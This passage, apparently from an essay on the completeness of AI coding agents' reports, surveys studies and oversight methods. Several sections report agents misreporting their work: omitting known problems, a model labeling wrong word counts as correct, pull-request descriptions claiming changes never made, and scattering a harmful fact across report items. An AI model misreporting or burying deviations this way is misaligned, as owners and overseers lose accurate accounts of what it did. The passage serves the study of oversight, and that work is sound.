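Suppose the shop's report doesn't mention the three disabled tests (C). The agent may not know that a setup script it ran switched them off. It may know but consider them unimportant. Or training may have taught it to leave out anything awkward, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. The owner gets the same report in each case, but the remedies differ. Better checks help an agent that didn't notice, and better information about the owner helps one that misjudged what matters. Neither does much about an agent that learned in training to leave such things out.

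### What agents know but don't report

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much agents know about their work that their reports don't convey. Agents worked on 37 programming tasks in four stages: investigating the problem, fixing it, testing the fix and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, the researchers asked questions about the work so far, such as what had failed and what risks remained. This produced 4,799 usable questions.

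A copy of the agent answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A model that had read the full record scored 92.7%, but one that had read only the agent's reports scored 52.0%. Even at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the model with only the reports scored 34.8 points lower than the one with the full record. In one task, the agent discovered that some users who changed their password could get a server error on their other devices instead of a normal logout, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

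Some questions were about details that few supervisors need, such as the names of test scripts. But the gap was still 36.1 points for the facts that two models independently agreed would matter to a supervisor. So ignorance doesn't explain most of these omissions. However, the questions all came from the record, so the 93.6% figure doesn't measure how many of its own deviations an agent notices. The agent in the shop could answer every question about its trace and still not know that it had dropped a condition from the sales query.

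Many of the missing facts did appear in the reports, but too vaguely to be useful. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail. Adding a bare mention to a report made no measurable difference, while adding the supporting evidence improved the score by about 19 points over a mention alone. (The researchers used the correct answers to choose that evidence, so an agent might not do as well.)

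### Assumptions behind a prediction

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk. In one setting, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which cases to investigate. They want to know how likely someone is to report a child again within six months if nobody investigates now. Past records can mislead a prediction model because some families received help after an investigation, which may have lowered their risk. One solution is to train the model only on cases that nobody investigated.

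This works only if investigated and uninvestigated children with similar records would have fared alike without an investigation. If hotline workers reacted to something worrying that they never wrote down, the uninvestigated children were safer than their records indicate, and the predictions for the investigated children will be too low. Anyone who uses the predictions needs to know about this assumption.

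When the researchers told the models to use this method, nearly all the code used it. But among responses with suitable code, only 13 of 534 (2.4%) from the initial six models named any such assumption. Among those from five frontier models available in September 2026, 95 of 450 (21.1%) did.

Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, compared with 25 of 120 for the other four frontier models. In a similar healthcare task, all five models together named an assumption in only 17 of 150 responses, so Opus 5.5 did so in at most 17. A model that reliably names an assumption in one setting may therefore leave it out in another.

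These rates don't show why the models left the assumption out. The user had chosen the method, so a model could have taken the assumption for granted or considered it the user's responsibility. The models also wrote single responses instead of working for hours.

Frontier models were more open about problems in their own choice of method. Without guidance, they often trained on all the child-welfare cases. In 86 of 150 responses, the explanation described the problem but the code didn't solve it, and 63 of those 86 included a warning that the predictions didn't estimate the risk without an investigation. Frontier models also rarely made misleading claims about what they had estimated. When the prompt explained how the predictions would be used, such claims appeared in 2 of their 1,350 responses, compared with 131 of 1,619 from the initial models.

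### Omissions that make the work look better

It is harder to show that an agent leaves something out because the omission makes its work look better. The best evidence is an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). After each answer, the model wrote a separate "confession" in which it listed its instructions, said whether it had followed each one, and noted any difficult judgment calls. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the answer.

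In its confession, the model sometimes admitted to shortcuts that it had hidden in its answer. In one case it had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled them "(12)" and "(18)" even though the counts were wrong, then acknowledged the failure in its confession. The model could identify the problem when it had a reason to, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the misleading labels.

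In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model had broken instructions in 22% of cases, it would have left one violation in five unconfessed.

Most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. A confession can weaken the incentive to hide a deviation, but it does little about deviations the agent never noticed. The method also needs a judge that can recognize an incomplete confession. That is easy when the task is to count words, but if an agent says after a weekend's work that it has nothing else to disclose, checking the claim may take as long as reviewing the work.

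### Pull requests that don't match their code

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, with a description for its reviewers. Because the code and the description are both public, researchers can compare them on a large scale. Three studies from early 2026 used the same collection of 33,596 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

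In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests. They scored each pull request's description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fit the task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot.

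The 1.7% figure shouldn't reassure anyone, because the measure behind it is crude. In a test on 600 descriptions that the researchers had labeled by hand, the measure found only 55% of the clearly inconsistent ones, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms. It would probably also miss a description that covered a large change accurately but omitted the one line that made a folder public. Yang and colleagues, who checked reports claim by claim, found problems in far more of them.

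The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that were at least partly inconsistent:

| Most common mismatches | Share |
|---|---|
| The description claims changes that the agent never made | 45.4% |
| The description leaves out significant changes | 22.0% |
| The description is incomplete or contains placeholder text | 18.8% |

The five other types made up the rest. Omissions were the most common problem for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%).

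Developers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Those they accepted took 55.8 hours to merge on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. Much of the difference in acceptance comes from Copilot, so we can't conclude from it that reviewers noticed the bad descriptions and lost trust. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those. Some may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 83%.

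The delay in merging also varied widely between agents. Inconsistent pull requests from Codex took 38.6 hours to merge, compared with 5.7 hours for its consistent ones. Inconsistent pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Claude Code merged faster than consistent ones, but there were only 14 of them. Both links remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the task and the size of the change, but the study can't show that the descriptions caused the difference.

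*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares the agents' pull requests with 6,618 written by people. In samples of about 600 from each group, it measures how similar the texts were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Agents described individual saved changes better than people did (0.72 against 0.68), but their summaries of whole pull requests matched those individual descriptions slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). The differences are small, and similarity doesn't show whether a summary left out anything important. Still, agents seem to lose their advantage when they have to combine many steps into one account, as a report requires.

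*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex used the most headings and lists and had the highest acceptance rate, 82.6%. Its median pull request closed after 0.02 hours, or about a minute, which is hardly enough time to compare a description with the code. Acceptance therefore isn't good evidence that the description was complete, though some users may have reviewed the work before opening the pull request. Changes that are easy to describe may also be easy to accept.

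The agents opened these pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, and their developers have since replaced the models behind them. The types of mismatch are still worth checking for, but the rates may no longer apply.

### Hiding a bad item among harmless ones

Companies, like agents, can disclose a fact and still hide it, and US courts address this with the "buried facts" doctrine. In a 2001 case about the ladder maker Werner, the appeals judge Rosenn explained that a disclosure can be inadequate if it hides a fact in a huge document, or scatters the pieces so that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't see how they fit together. In an earlier case, shareholders were told at the start of a document that accepting an offer would leave them with "similar" voting rights, and on the second-to-last page that their rights would shrink substantially.

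The shop's agent could scatter related facts in the same way. It could report in item 9 that it changed the upload settings, in item 23 that the "uploads" folder is public, and in item 31 that it saved a customer list in "uploads" as a backup. Each item is accurate, but the owner has to combine all three to learn that customers' addresses are online.

Richards, Layton & Finger's *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (2020) describes a Delaware case in which shareholders would have had to do a similar calculation, taking 40% of $14.025 million to find that a financial adviser's affiliate stood to receive about $5.6 million. The court said that one would expect such conflicts of interest to appear "in plain English in one place". An agent can do the same by describing the exposed addresses in a single item near the top.

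Information in a long document isn't necessarily buried. In the Werner case, family members claimed that the company had buried a stock plan for its managers, but the court found that a letter announcing the plan and a note describing it in the annual report were adequate disclosure.

A short report doesn't prove that an agent is being candid either, because length is an ambiguous sign. *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (2023) shows the same ambiguity in an economic model where companies choose between simple and complex disclosures. If investors expect companies with bad news to hide it in complex documents, they distrust complexity, and companies with good news keep their disclosures simple. But the opposite pattern can also be stable, with investors treating simple disclosures as evasive.

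### Rules that the user sets in advance

The owner can take some decisions away from the agent by setting rules on Friday evening that require it to report every test it disables, every change in who can open a file, and every change in how it calculates dates or amounts. These three rules would cover the folder, the tests, the time zone (D) and the rounding rule (E). A program could check the first two rules.

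The risk-prediction study suggests that models follow explicit instructions well. When the prompt gave the goal, the assumption and the method, 99–100% of the code was suitable. But models that received only the method used it and seldom mentioned the assumption behind it. A user who wants to know the assumptions may have to ask for them.

Writing rules takes time and foresight. Rules can't cover a type of deviation the user never thought of, such as a backup file full of addresses. The agent still has to decide whether a borderline item falls under a rule, unless a program can check it.

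### A second model that reads the trace

Another model can check the report or select the items itself. Yang and colleagues built a checker from GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 2,356 claims in 409 reports. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Detailed instructions on what to look for helped considerably. When the researchers only asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

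A checker of this kind starts from the report's claims, so it can't flag a deviation the report omits. If developers used it in training and rewarded only the absence of false claims, agents could score well by saying less. Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether any such reward scores an accurate report above two others about the same work, one that overstates it and one that hedges too much.

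The second model has to start from the trace to find omissions. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite reports at about the same total length. The share of questions a reader could answer rose from 67% to about 75%. Telling the model which types of information to focus on made no further difference. Reports could therefore hold more useful information without getting longer, but readers still couldn't answer about a quarter of the questions.

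Having a second model read a weekend's trace takes computing time and gives that model access to everything in it, including the salary file. The second model may also miss the same deviations as the first. If each misses 20% of material deviations, together they miss 4% when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when they miss the same ones. A model from another company may make different mistakes, but it can't find what the trace doesn't show.

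### Learning from what the user acts on

An agent could also adjust its threshold to the owner's behavior. If the owner always asks about changes to invoices and never about log files, later reports can include more about invoices and less about log files. This takes the owner almost no effort and suits an agent that works for the same person every week.

The owner can respond only to items they see. If the agent never mentions time zones, it gets no feedback that could change its estimate. It can avoid this by occasionally including an item from below the threshold, though this will waste some of the owner's attention.

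Serious deviations may also be too rare to learn from. A weekly report with eight items gives the agent about 400 responses a year, but perhaps none of them concerns a public folder. A user who ignores an item may have been tired or may not have understood it.

Users' choices also depend on what the agent tells them. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which Herdağdelen and colleagues randomly assigned agents preferences about how to set up an analysis. Expert analysts followed their agent's preference in 86% of choices. If an agent plays down an item and then learns from the owner's lack of interest, it is partly learning from its own judgment of the item.

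### Random checks of omitted items

The owner can also check a random sample of what the agent left out. Suppose the report lists eight of the 40 deviations, and one of the 32 it omits is material. If the owner checks five omitted items, the chance of finding the material one is 5/32, or about 16%. If the agent makes one such omission every week and the owner checks five items each time, the chance of finding at least one within ten weeks is about 82%.

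Random checks are therefore better at measuring how often an agent omits something material than at catching a particular omission. After ten weeks, the owner has checked 50 of 320 omitted items. If two of those 50 were material, the best estimate is that the agent left out about 13 material deviations in total, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 44. A company that pools checks from many users could get a much more precise estimate.

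Each check of five items takes the owner a couple of minutes, or longer if they have to look at the code. The owner may still not see why an item matters. If the sample comes from the agent's own list, it can't include anything the agent didn't notice. Drawing some of the sample from the changed files would help the owner find things the agent didn't notice, but not steps it skipped.

### Scoring the selection

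To compare these methods, a researcher needs a score for each report. Suppose five of the shop's 40 deviations are material (A to E), and the report lists eight items, four of which are material:

| | Material | Not material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the report | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Left out | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 40 |

Recall is the share of material deviations that the report includes, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Precision is the share of the report's items that are material, here 4 of 8, or 50%.

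Precision and recall are both necessary. A report that lists every deviation has 100% recall but only 12.5% precision, while one that flags just the table, the folder and the tests has 100% precision but only 60% recall. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. The agent classified 35 of the 40 deviations correctly, or 87.5%, but an agent that reported nothing would get the same score by being right about the 35 trivial ones.

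Recall also counts every material deviation equally. In the original euro estimates, the five were worth €3,990 together. A report that omits only the rounding rule and one that omits only the public folder both have 80% recall, but the first covers 98% of that value and the second covers 52%.

Recall also doesn't measure whether the reader could understand an item or would get that far down the list. A strict scorer could count an item only if someone who read the report could say what happened and what to do about it. If the report describes the tests as "adjusted test configuration" and the folder as "changed upload settings", neither counts, and recall drops from 80% to 40%.

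### Who labels the items

These scores depend on who decides which deviations are material. Suppose the report lists A to D and four trivial items, and three people label the full list of 40:

| Person | Deviations they consider material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A to E | 80% | 50% |
| Programmer | A to D, but not the rounding rule | 100% | 50% |
| Accountant | A to E and three renamed columns | 50% | 50% |

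The report is the same each time, and each person has a sensible reason for their labels. The accountant knows which columns the quarterly import needs. For a report to the owner, the owner's labels should probably come first, but the owner may not know about the import.

Models' judgments also differ. The two models that judged relevance for Xu and colleagues agreed on 86.6% of 187 questions, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.64. People and models can disagree much more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model and a human coder judge whether the log supported each of 99 claims from agents' reports. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported and the human 36%, and kappa was 0.19. These claims were harder than average because they were sampled from those that simple matching rules couldn't settle. But a developer who relied on that model would have thought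 the reports much more accurate than the human coder did.

Timing can also affect the labels. If the old system turns out to have used UTC all along, the time-zone assumption looks harmless in April, but on Monday morning nobody knew that, and the owner had good reason to check. Labelers should use only what the agent could have known when it wrote the report. They should also label the deviations before they see the report, so that the agent's choices don't influence theirs.

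Finally, labelers can judge only the deviations on their list. A list from the agent omits the 41st deviation, the condition missing from the sales query. Once someone adds this deviation to the owner's five material ones, the report includes four of six, and its recall falls from 80% to 67%.
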